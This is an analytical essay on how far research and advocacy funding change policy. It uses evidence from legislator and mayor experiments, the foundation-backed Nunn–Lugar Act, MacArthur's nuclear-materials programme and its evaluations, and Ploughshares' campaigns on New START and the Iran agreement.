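The veterans' experiment also tested whether legislators use research when someone else delivers it, by having a member of the legislature's own staff give the same briefings to another randomly chosen group. In that group, support for the bills rose by 4 percentage points. (The raw gap was over 10 points, but two popular bills had by chance been assigned disproportionately to the staffer.) Camp and colleagues conclude that non-partisan staff may have a credibility advantage over outside advocates. The experiment had only one staffer and one advocate, so personal differences could also explain why their results differed, although the same staffer had raised support by about 5 points in an experiment the year before. If credibility is the reason, a donor may do better by training experts who then work inside government than by sending the same experts to lobby it.

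The best evidence that research can directly change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors would pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, valued studies with larger samples more highly, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about existing evidence that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

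Officials do not always use evidence produced in their own cities. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to government communications. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases. Strong results did not make adoption much more likely. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city already sent. An improved version could replace the old one, whereas the city had to find staff and money to keep sending a new message. The researchers attributed most of the difference to organisational inertia.

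These cities had volunteered for trials of cheap and mostly uncontroversial changes, so 27% may be high for research in general. The finding weakens the case for funding another study of a measure that experts already trust. Donors might achieve more by paying to find an agency with an existing routine that the measure fits into.

Estimates of the overall return on research are much more favourable. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine a country that stops all research for a year. It saves the share of national income it spends on research, s, but loses a year of growth, g, in every later year. With a discount rate of r, the benefit of research per dollar is then

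(g / r) / s

The estimated return on research is about $13 per dollar, given growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of income. After allowing for delays and for the other investment that growth requires, Jones and Summers still find it hard to get below $4. This is an average over all research, not a marginal return. It also depends on firms adopting useful inventions because they profit from them, and no firm would profit in that way from a study of how to prevent an accidental nuclear launch.

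### From small decisions to catastrophic risks

The largest effects in these experiments come from places where officials hear little from the public. The New Hampshire House has 400 members for about 1.4 million people, so each represents roughly 3,500. A member of the US House of Representatives has more than 750,000 constituents, and three e-mails would go unnoticed. Messages have also become easier to send since Bergan's experiment. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* surveyed state legislators and found that a higher volume of messages did not change their response to prominent issues and made them less responsive on obscure ones. In Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?*, New Hampshire legislators say that their colleagues disregard testimony sent online.

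Studies of more prominent disputes often measure a step before the decision itself. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues randomised e-mails to 119,362 supporters of Britain's main anti-Brexit organisation in 2019 to test whether the e-mails got people to write to their members of parliament, not whether any member voted differently. In *Policy Influence*, a study of rule-making by US agencies, coalitions did better when they enlisted more members of Congress, but there was little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly made them more successful. Groups may decide whether to run such campaigns based on how likely they think they are to win, so this finding does not show whether pressure works.

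A mayor can send reminder letters without anyone else's agreement, whereas a national law or treaty usually needs several bodies to agree. Suppose a measure needs three independent approvals, each with a 30% chance. Its chance of adoption is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If a briefing raises one body's chance by 10 points, as the briefings did in Brazil, the overall chance rises to only 3.6%. Raising all three by 10 points would bring it to 6.4%. The same persuasive effect therefore adds far less to the chance of adoption when power is divided, unless one body is the only real obstacle, as may be the case when a president already favours the measure and a few senators are undecided.

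The number of votes a campaign needs matters in a similar way. Winning over 12 members of a 100-seat chamber won't pass a bill that starts with 30 supporters, but it will pass one that starts with 45. So A′ can be near zero for years and then briefly become very large. An average over many ordinary bills will overestimate A′ most of the time and underestimate it when a bill is close to passing.

Even so, Kang's estimate gives a rough ceiling for routine lobbying in Washington. At $3 million or more for 1.2 percentage points, $10 million buys at most 4 points if each dollar does as much as the last and nobody opposes it, so A′ would be no more than 0.04. In the model's field where experts know what to do and governments are not acting, research overtook advocacy only when A′ fell below 0.0056. Advocates could therefore be a seventh as effective as the energy industry at this ceiling and still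 match research there. They might well be less effective than that, because a group that wants limits on a powerful industry has fewer favours to offer and more opponents. Energy firms can offer jobs, local knowledge and campaign money, and they were often asking for tax credits or loan guarantees.

There is no comparable figure for K′, the equivalent for research. The Brazilian and American city studies start with measures that already work and follow what officials do with them, so they bear on A rather than K′. They imply that a donor who pays for a study should also pay someone to take it to the officials who could use it. This costs little compared with most research programmes, and in Brazil it changed policy in about one municipality in ten.

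## Funding nuclear policy research before and after a political opening

Since the early 1980s, American foundations have funded much the same kinds of nuclear work: university research, dialogue with experts from rival countries and the training of specialists. Congress drew on this work in 1991 when it agreed to help secure the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The MacArthur Foundation spent $100.8 million on such work between 2014 and 2020, but the evaluators it hired could see no clear path from the grants to their goals. Comparing the two periods gives a rough idea of how much the effect of research depends on political conditions that funders don't control.

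### Building a field in the 1980s

MacArthur set up its peace and security programme in 1984. Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science, led this work and recruited Ruth Adams from the Pugwash Conferences as the first director. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) called it a particularly interesting case for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, Adams brought Pugwash's emphasis on collaboration and conversation with her, and the foundation gave research and writing grants to journalists and activists as well as established academics. By 2023 it had made nearly 2,000 grants worth about $550 million. One of them, in the late 1980s, sent American scientists aboard a Soviet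 warship carrying cruise missiles to take joint measurements. John Holdren, then a MacArthur board member, doubts that anyone else would have paid for it.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large foundation, began a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, a year after David Hamburg became its president. Hamburg was a psychiatrist who had helped organise a Pugwash meeting on crisis prevention in 1978. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) gathers foundation reports, histories and participants' recollections of what came of this spending. Carnegie, MacArthur and the W. Alton Jones Foundation supported a group of American and Soviet scientists who developed arms control options for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The foundations also paid for researchers and politicians to meet at a series of dinners in Washington and at week-long seminars that the Aspen Institute, a policy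 forum, held for members of Congress.

MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between December 1984 and December 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. With this money and Carnegie's, John Steinbruner of Brookings worked with Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford on "cooperative security", the idea that the two superpowers should secure and reduce their arsenals together. Carnegie then funded a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force through grants to Brookings. Its best-known product, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, by Carter and his Harvard colleagues, examined how Moscow could lose control of its weapons if the country broke up. Hamburg later recalled that Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, sat with him on a steering committee for the proliferation work.

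### The vote of November 1991

In August 1991 a failed coup against Gorbachev made a Soviet collapse look possible. Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest when a participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the United States had to help keep Soviet weapons under central control. Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, wanted to send $1 billion in humanitarian aid. They combined their ideas in an amendment to the defence bill that covered humanitarian aid, the transport, storage and dismantling of nuclear and chemical weapons, the conversion of arms factories, environmental clean-up, and housing for discharged officers. The White House gave it little support, and many in Congress saw it as foreign aid. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

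Meanwhile, four Soviet visitors were asking Washington for help. In late October Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, security also suffered as the Soviet military fell apart, with guards going unpaid for months, some deserting, and power cuts disabling alarms and cameras.

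On 19 November Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar, and Carter presented the Harvard study's findings. Carter then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a new bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators. The Senate passed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, usually known as Nunn–Lugar, by 86 votes to 8, probably on 25 November, although Carter and Perry remembered the date as the 28th. President George H. W. Bush signed the act, which authorised $500 million from the Pentagon's budget, on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly.

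In March 1992 Carnegie subsidised a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Nunn, Lugar, two other senators, Carter, Perry and Hamburg. Afterwards the senators persuaded Congress to add factory conversion, clean-up and officers' housing to the programme. Carter and Perry joined the Clinton administration, where Carter was directly responsible for the programme and Perry eventually became Secretary of Defense. By December 2009, according to Lugar, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 tonnes of chemical weapons.

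### Urgency or content

Nobody can say how many of the 86 votes the briefings won, because several other things changed in the same fortnight. Soskis reports that some accounts treat the withdrawn bill as a kind of scientific control, since Congress refused it and then accepted a similar one after senators heard Carter. But the new bill had a Republican sponsor and had dropped much of what looked like foreign aid, and Congress was about to leave for the year. The Soviet appeals may also have begun to persuade senators. In a 1999 article, Lugar himself emphasised the warnings of Russian leaders. Sara Kutchesfahani, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the act, argues that the Soviet visitors made it a question of American security rather than charity. Soskis doubts this, because American researchers had been making the same argument.

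Soskis also leaves open how far the Harvard study shaped the text of the law. Carter helped to draft it, and a former member of his centre told Kutchesfahani that without the study's findings Congress might have lacked the content for a response. Comparing the two bills suggests that the study played a smaller role. Nunn–Aspin already covered the transport, storage and dismantling of weapons, as well as factory conversion, clean-up and housing, which Congress restored in 1992. Aides to Nunn and Lugar were also working on a similar scheme before they met Carter. The study therefore probably did more to convince senators that the danger was urgent than to supply the remedy, although the researchers' ideas could have reached Nunn earlier, through years of Carnegie meetings.

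A convincing case for urgency could still have been very valuable. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the programme cut the yearly chance that a stolen weapon would destroy a city from 1% to 0.5%, and that such an attack would kill 100,000 people. Starting the programme a year earlier would save 500 lives on average, and starting it three months earlier would save 125. If the relevant grants cost $20 million, that is $40,000 per life saved for the year and $160,000 for the three months. Soskis had not worked out what the foundations actually spent. Critics also complained that the programme started slowly. If negotiations with the new states caused the delay, an early vote may have saved less time than it seems.

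The foundations' earlier spending is harder to value. The Harvard team was still working on its study that autumn, and the former member of Carter's centre recalled that Nunn's interest had sped it up. So Carnegie and MacArthur had experts who understood the Soviet system and whom senators already trusted, but no finished proposal. A detailed plan written in 1985 would have assumed a stable Soviet Union and been useless by 1991, whereas the experts could adapt. In the earlier formula, stored research only loses value over time, so the formula underrates the value of keeping capable people in a field.

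Soskis counts Nunn's own thinking as a separate cause, but the foundations' meetings may have influenced that too. Nunn's Moscow visit began at an Aspen Institute conference, and both foundations supported the Institute's seminars for legislators. Counting this decade of contacts strengthens the case for the foundations' influence, but the evidence is also vaguer. Even Scott Kohler, who wrote up the act for the casebook that Karnofsky found too generous to foundations, thought it a gross oversimplification to draw a straight line from the grants to the law.

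### The fall in warheads

Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's peace and security work from 1987 to 2005, makes a much larger claim. She told the foundation that "we went from 68,000 down to about 12,700 warheads" as a result of Nunn–Lugar, and that the weapons might have stayed where they were without the people who had been thinking about a safer world.

That is a fall of 55,300 warheads, and the 7,514 that Lugar credited to the programme make up about 14% of it. Nunn–Lugar dealt with the former Soviet arsenal, but the United States also scrapped thousands of its own weapons. Much of the fall had other causes. The Cold War was ending, and the superpowers had been negotiating cuts since the 1980s. In September 1991, two months before the Senate voted, Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Gorbachev responded with his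 own cuts. Russia also agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sell it as fuel for American power stations.

Philanthropy may have influenced some of these decisions too, for example by paying for experiments in verifying arms agreements, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the fall. For more recent years, *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation commissioned by MacArthur, found no link between the foundation's grants and the number of warheads in the world. A defensible version of Benedict's claim is that foundation-funded experts helped speed up a programme that eliminated about 7,500 warheads by 2009.

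The total number of warheads is a poor measure of what Nunn–Lugar achieved, because it counts a warhead in an unguarded depot the same as a secured one, which is far less dangerous. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up during the 1990s, which left one nuclear state where there could have been four. Ukraine had reasons of its own, including the cost of maintaining the weapons, so American help was again only one of the causes.

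### MacArthur's bet on weapons-usable material

In December 2015 the MacArthur Foundation's board endorsed Nuclear Challenges, one of the foundation's large, time-limited programmes known as "Big Bets". The strategy aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, at least one of which is needed to build a nuclear weapon, and to eliminate the world's stocks. The foundation expected to help bring about a stable "nuclear regime" (the treaties, norms and institutions that restrain nuclear weapons) by 2025 and a global agreement on the materials by 2030.

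Political conditions seemed favourable at first, because President Obama's Nuclear Security Summits had led many countries to reduce or give up weapons-usable nuclear material between 2010 and 2016. Donald Trump's election changed that outlook. In 2017 MacArthur's board moved more money into protecting existing agreements, but it kept the same three approaches of developing proposals for officials, supporting dialogue between countries, and strengthening organisations and experts. From October 2014 to June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants to 88 organisations, averaging about $440,000 and including some that predated its formal strategy. It funded no public campaigns, because it thought they would be expensive and might not work.

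Gienapp and colleagues work for ORS Impact, a consultancy that MacArthur hired in November 2017. Between May 2019 and June 2020 they interviewed and surveyed grantees, officials, outside experts and other funders, and read grant reports. They also tracked bills on nuclear issues and analysed public statements about them by members of Congress. They had no comparison group, so they looked for conclusions that several kinds of evidence supported. They acknowledge that it was hard to isolate the effect of a particular set of grants.

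The strategy sorted gains into three categories. A palliative gain slows a decline, a stabilising gain prevents one, and a transformative gain makes things better than before. The strategy forecast transformative gains from work on nuclear materials and on Congress, and more modest gains from work on relations with Russia and North Korea. These categories give a funder credit for defensive work, which a simple count of new laws would miss. But nobody knows how bad the decline would have been without the grants, so a funder can describe almost any outcome short of collapse as palliative progress.

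### Four gains on nuclear materials

The clearest success the evaluators found was the closure of an unfinished plant in South Carolina. In a 2000 agreement with Russia, the United States promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium, and it planned to use the plant to turn half of that into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for power stations. For many years, grantees argued that this would make the plutonium easier to steal or misuse, and proposed ways to dispose of it directly. In 2017 Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction, and the project ended in 2018. Officials confirmed that the grantees had influenced the debate, but the projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, which was a powerful reason to stop regardless of their arguments. The government has since planned to make plutonium cores for bombs at the same site.

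Grantees also made progress on the highly enriched uranium that fuels American submarines. They argued for low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to turn into a weapon, and suggested research as a first step. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019, and congressional staff confirmed the grantees' influence. The Navy remained resistant, and no submarine changed its fuel. The grantees' advocacy secured public money for more research, which is how advocacy can raise K in the simple model, but the sums were small.

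Japan's 1988 nuclear agreement with the United States allowed either side to reopen the terms after 30 years, so a donor could prepare for this opening years in advance, which isn't possible with a coup. In 2015 a grantee saw the date as a chance to press for a smaller plutonium stockpile. In July 2018 the Japanese government acknowledged for the first time that it needed to reduce the stockpile, and its Atomic Energy Commission later adopted some of the grantee's specific recommendations. Former American officials confirmed that the grantee had been involved and influential.

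In the evaluators' remaining example, a grantee helped Finland's nuclear regulator develop a tamper-proof record of the waste in an underground store. The regulator was still testing the record when the evaluators reported. This technical pilot may prove useful elsewhere, but it has not yet changed policy.

In all four cases, officials were already working on the problem when the grantees offered advice. The evaluators call these examples illustrative, so there may have been others. Only the MOX decision ended anything, and none had yet removed any plutonium or uranium from a stockpile.

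### No clear path to the goals

The evaluators found no "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 or a global agreement by 2030. Estimated world stocks of highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, less than the margin of error of about 130 tonnes. Plutonium stocks rose from 505 to 520 tonnes. Grantees had helped prepare a treaty to ban further production of these materials for weapons, but formal talks never began. The United States withdrew from several agreements, including the Iran nuclear deal. The evaluators judged the regime considerably weaker than when the strategy started.

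The figures on MacArthur's work in Congress are weak evidence of its influence. MacArthur supported 18 fellowships for nuclear specialists, nearly all in the offices of members of Congress. In the Congress that began in 2019, members who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. But an office that wants a nuclear specialist probably cares about nuclear policy already, and the evaluators could not tell whether the fellows had made the difference. The number of members who regularly discussed nuclear issues online rose from 17 in 2016 to 27 in 2019, but most of them took positions contrary to those MacArthur supported.

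Gienapp and colleagues suspected that the strategy relied too heavily on an "inside game" of informing officials. Grantees could usually reach mid-level staff, but presidents and ministers made the decisions. Some congressional officials also thought grantees misjudged the legislative calendar or what drove members' votes. The 88 organisations had many different aims and competed for the same few funders, and several told the evaluators they had not clearly understood the strategy when they received their grants. Interviewees suggested adding public pressure, for example in districts with a nuclear facility. MacArthur had funded no such campaigns, so the evaluators could not test whether public pressure would have worked better.

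The contrast with 1991 is partly due to what the researchers were asking for. Nunn–Lugar needed a majority in Congress and the president's signature. It did not require the United States to give up any weapons, and the Soviet side was asking for the money. A global agreement on nuclear materials needs the consent of rival governments, several of which see the material as essential to their security. Relations between the United States and Russia were deteriorating, and the Trump administration questioned the value of multilateral agreements. In the simple model, A was close to zero for this goal, so even excellent research could add very little in the short run. The evaluators found no sign that grantees could consistently open a policy window or keep one from closing.

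The comparison is unfair to MacArthur's programme in one respect, because Nunn–Lugar is famous for having succeeded, whereas the evaluators assessed MacArthur's whole portfolio after less than six years. Had they visited Carnegie's grantees in the spring of 1991, eight years into that programme, they might have reported respected studies, well-attended dinners and useful contacts in Moscow, but no resulting law. Their finding is good evidence that the 2025 and 2030 targets were unrealistic, but weaker evidence about whether the research would be useful if conditions changed.

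The evaluation also has gaps. For the work on American weapons policy, the evaluators relied only on a survey of grantees. They left out four grants related to India and Pakistan, and thought it too early to judge newer projects, such as the search for alternatives to nuclear deterrence. They did not estimate what would have happened without the grants or what each gain cost. Dividing the $100.8 million by the four successes would not give the cost of each, because much of the money paid for dialogue and other work that was not aimed at a particular decision.

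### Closing the programme

The MacArthur Foundation reviewed its Nuclear Challenges strategy in late 2020 and decided to end it earlier than planned. The foundation counts 52 closing grants worth about $30 million, of which nearly $26 million went to four purposes. In the *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), evaluators rated progress on these purposes on a scale from no progress through "some" and "mixed" to "good".

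| Purpose | Grants | Grantees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the field's main organisations going | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |
| Bringing in new people and organisations | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reducing the security risks of nuclear power's expansion | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |

The ratings draw on 62 interviews, 32 of them with grantees, and on grant reports and publications. Fewer than half of the ten main organisations had found any replacement funding, though all had tried, which qualifies the highest rating. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. If trained people mattered most in 1991, money spent on recruits may lose its value quickly when there are no jobs to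 keep them.

The evaluators thought the field's main strength was its large stock of publications and expertise, but found that it had not engaged the public in building political power behind its aims. Deterrence had become more polarising, and American policy was moving away from arms control and towards a build-up. By this account the field had enough studies but lacked political support, much as it had in 2020.

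People can read MacArthur's departure as an admission of failure or as a change of priorities. The foundation said that Big Bets are temporary and that its review found the goals out of reach in the time allowed. The 2020 evaluation by Gienapp and colleagues supports the second reason, but they recommended changing the strategy, not exiting, and described MacArthur as well placed to protect the regime. They also attributed much of the trouble to events outside grantees' control.

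The evidence that MacArthur left because its priorities changed is mainly the timing. John Palfrey became president in September 2019, succeeding Julia Stasch, who had led the foundation when it launched the strategy, and the review came about a year later. The closing programme also gave new weight to diversity, in line with a foundation-wide commitment called the Just Imperative. This evidence is circumstantial, and both explanations could be true, since a new president may be quicker to act on a disappointing evaluation. Either way, the decision to leave adds nothing to the evaluators' findings about the grants, because a foundation can abandon work that is succeeding slowly or keep paying for work that has failed.

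Grantees, other funders and outside experts wished that MacArthur had stayed. The foundation had been the largest funder of nuclear work since 2016. GiveWell's *nuclear security* estimates that major American foundations gave about $30 million a year to work on nuclear weapons. MacArthur's average of nearly $18 million a year between 2014 and 2020 would be more than half of that, although the two figures may not cover the same years or activities. Organisations that depended on MacArthur would probably have put paying their existing staff ahead of expanding public campaigning.

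Some donors have kept the older approach. Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund pays for proposals that are ready to use when a political window opens, for unofficial talks between major powers, and for technically trained people to enter government. Carnegie and MacArthur funded similar work in the 1980s, with the same risk that the experts will have moved on to other work before a government wants their advice. Longview is also a founding member of the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers and often shares the cost of grants with other funders.

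## Campaigns for a single decision on the New START and Iran agreements

MacArthur didn't fund public campaigns on nuclear weapons, but the Ploughshares Fund, a San Francisco foundation that raises its money from other donors, specialised in them. In 2010 it campaigned for the Senate to approve New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and in 2015 for Congress to let the Iran nuclear agreement stand. Both decisions were the ones it wanted. New START stayed in force for 15 years, but the United States abandoned the Iran agreement after less than three.

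### Pooled gifts and a co-ordinated network

Sally Lilienthal founded the Ploughshares Fund in the early 1980s. According to the fund's *2010 Annual Report* (2010), donors gave from $10 to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the year to June 2010, the fund awarded $6.5 million in grants. The smallest grant was $2,000, for a French translation of a report, and the largest was $650,000, for the institute behind Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. Only four grants exceeded $150,000.

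US tax rules treat a treaty that needs the Senate's consent as legislation, so pressing senators to approve New START counted as lobbying. As a public charity, Ploughshares could employ its own lobbyist, and private foundations could give it general support. The Hewlett Foundation's *Ploughshares Fund* (2010) records a general support grant of $350,000 in November 2010, partly to educate policymakers about the importance of considering New START "in a timely fashion".

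Ploughshares also directed its grantees as a group. In January 2010 it brought together about fifty experts and campaigners to agree on a strategy for the year. Its staff then co-ordinated technical specialists, retired officers, religious leaders and local organisers, and held private dinners for officials, congressional staff and outside experts. It rushed extra funding to its network in the last few months of the Iran campaign.

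### Finding nine Republicans for New START

A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. By December 2010 the Democrats and their independent allies held 58 seats, so New START could need nine Republican votes. The two most senior Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Jon Kyl, opposed it.

Ploughshares paid the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, $100,000 to lead the campaign in Congress. Another $25,000 paid for research to find colleagues and friends who might sway senators, at least four of whom seemed open to persuasion. The campaign focused particularly on two Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee, Johnny Isakson of Georgia and Bob Corker of Tennessee. Georgia groups generated more than 800 calls and 1,700 letters to Isakson and helped place 12 opinion articles in newspapers. In Tennessee, 75 ministers signed a private letter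 to Corker, and a coalition placed 1,300 calls to his office. Both men voted for the treaty in committee. On 22 December the full Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

Nine of the fund's grants for 2009–10 mention New START. They total $880,000, although some also covered other work. Including grants to five groups that supplied retired officers, religious leaders or media help, the total is about $1.4 million. That figure excludes staff time and any grants made in the second half of 2010.

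Isakson told a constituent that he "had no idea that this many people in Georgia cared about nuclear weapons". The campaign had evidently caught his attention, but 2,500 messages from a state of 9.7 million people is about a third as many per resident as in Bergan's New Hampshire experiment. Georgia's other senator, Saxby Chambliss, voted no. The fund also gave $60,000 to a Utah group to press both of the state's senators. Robert Bennett voted yes and Orrin Hatch voted no. Bennett had already lost his party's nomination for another term, so he had less to fear from Republican voters. These comparisons suggest, but don't prove, that a senator's own circumstances can outweigh a campaign.

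### Rival explanations for the treaty's approval

In *Senate Approves New START Treaty*, Ploughshares claimed "a key role" in the result. The Carnegie Corporation claimed an important role for its grantees. Yet in April, just after the presidents signed the treaty, the Carnegie Corporation noted in *Grantees Instrumental in Bringing START, NPT and Global Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) that most observers already expected approval. The treaty also passed comfortably. It needed 65 of the 97 votes cast, and seven supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

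The administration did much of the persuading itself. Ploughshares' *New START Ratification and Next Steps* highlights officials' efforts to reassure undecided Republicans. The defence secretary and the country's most senior military officer backed the treaty, and the administration promised to modernise the nuclear arsenal. In *New START*, the sociologist Darwin Bond-Graham (2010) argued that the debate had cemented funding for missile defence and other new weapons while undermining opposition to them. By 2016 Ploughshares was campaigning against a plan to spend $1 trillion on nuclear weapons over 30 years. The government might have adopted such a plan without the treaty, but any concession made to win votes should count against the campaign.

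The best argument for the campaign is about timing. Republicans had gained six seats in the November elections, so Democrats and their allies would have only 53 seats in the Senate that met in January 2011. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, and three of them were about to leave. The same coalition would have had 63 votes in the new Senate, four short of the 67 needed if everyone voted. The campaign could have mattered a great deal if it helped bring the vote forward by a few weeks, but nobody has shown that it did.

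Research funding also contributed to New START. Lukas Haynes, who helped MacArthur make $50 million in grants on nuclear, biological and space weapons, noted that the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, had done research at a foundation-supported institute. Other officials had used their years outside government to explore common ground with Russian experts. Yet Haynes also held that "politics trumps all", recalling that in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests despite an endorsement from 32 Nobel prize-winning physicists.

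Ploughshares was still working on the test ban in 2010, when six of its grants, worth about $317,000, supported that treaty and not New START. They mostly paid for technical studies and briefings. The Senate approved New START, but the United States had still not ratified the test ban in 2016. Ploughshares had spent less on the test ban, but the administration had also put New START first and Russia had already signed New START, so the different results are weak evidence of the campaigners' skill.

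### The Iran agreement and the 34 senators

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Within a year Iran had cut its uranium stockpile by 98% and dismantled more than 13,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to a webinar panel of Ploughshares grantees that Ploughshares publicised.

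The agreement was not a treaty, so President Obama did not need two thirds of the Senate. A law passed that May instead gave Congress 60 days to review it and let Congress pass a resolution of disapproval, which would have stopped him from lifting many of the sanctions. Obama could veto the resolution, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, either 34 senators or 146 members of the House could sustain his veto.

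All 54 Senate Republicans opposed the Iran agreement, so the outcome depended on the 46 Democrats and allied independents. Obama could lose 12 of them and still have the 34 votes he needed to sustain a veto. Chuck Schumer of New York and Ben Cardin of Maryland opposed the agreement. Chris Coons of Delaware, who had doubts about what would happen when the limits expired, announced his support on 1 September, and Barbara Mikulski became the 34th supporter a day later. In the end, 42 senators supported it. On 10 September opponents fell two votes short of the 60 they needed to end debate, so the resolution to reject the agreement never reached Obama.

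Ploughshares was central to the campaign outside government for the Iran agreement. Its account, "How did we win?", describes a network of more than 85 organisations and 200 individuals, to which Ploughshares gave over $11 million in five years. The network organised letters from scientists, rabbis and military leaders, produced advertisements and sent supporters to legislators' town hall meetings in August 2015. The largest recipient that year was J Street, a liberal Jewish group. It and its education fund received $576,500, partly to mobilise Jewish support, according to JTA's *J Street Scored $576K Grant in White House 'Echo Chamber' Push*. The National Iranian American Council received more than $281,000. The groups occasionally consulted the White House, which later caused controversy.

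The fund's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) puts the campaign's cost at $12 million. It gives most of the credit to the administration and its allies in Congress, but claims that the network "helped make the difference between triumph and defeat". The vote count makes this hard to accept. To override a veto, opponents would have needed nine more senators and at least 17 more members of the House, where 162 voted to approve the agreement. Enough support in either chamber to block an override would have saved the agreement, so the network was decisive only if both groups would have switched sides without it. Most of these legislators were Democrats who were being asked to support their own president on his main foreign policy initiative, and his staff were lobbying them too.

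The campaign could have had a larger effect on whether Obama needed a veto, since two more defections would have forced him to use one. A veto would have embarrassed him without changing the outcome. The campaign may also have mattered earlier. In January 2014, 59 senators were sponsoring a bill that threatened new sanctions during the talks, and Iran had warned that new sanctions would end the negotiations. The bill never came to a vote. J Street, Ploughshares and others had been co-ordinating since late 2013, and a few wavering Democrats could have decided the matter then.

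The opposition's spending is another reason not to dismiss the campaign. In *Philanthropy and the Iran Nukes Deal*, Callahan reports that one donor, Bernard Marcus, gave nearly $11 million in one year to a think tank that favoured a tougher line, about as much as Ploughshares gave to its whole network in five years. Without any organised support for the agreement, more Democrats might have defected. Callahan also reports that from 2002 the Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for unofficial talks between former American and Iranian officials. The fund's president, Stephen Heintz, says the talks would not otherwise have happened, but he calls the sums small and does not claim that the talks produced the agreement.

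### Iran's programme since the American withdrawal

A president can make an agreement without the Senate's consent, but the next president can leave it as easily. Obama needed the support of only a third of one chamber for the Iran agreement, so his supporters never had to win over any Republican senators. Several Republican presidential candidates had promised to abandon the agreement. Ploughshares and its grantees worked to defend it after the 2016 election, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions.

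Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons and far above the agreement's ceiling of 3.67%. By the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that amount is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). International sanctions returned in the autumn, and Iran declared the 2015 agreement over in October, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares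 do Irã* (2026).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. In June American officials read journalists a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The memorandum has not led to working limits on Iran's nuclear programme. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. By November inspectors could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement, while Iran refused to discuss its nuclear programme until the war and an American naval blockade ended (India TV, *Trump rules out deal with Iran*).

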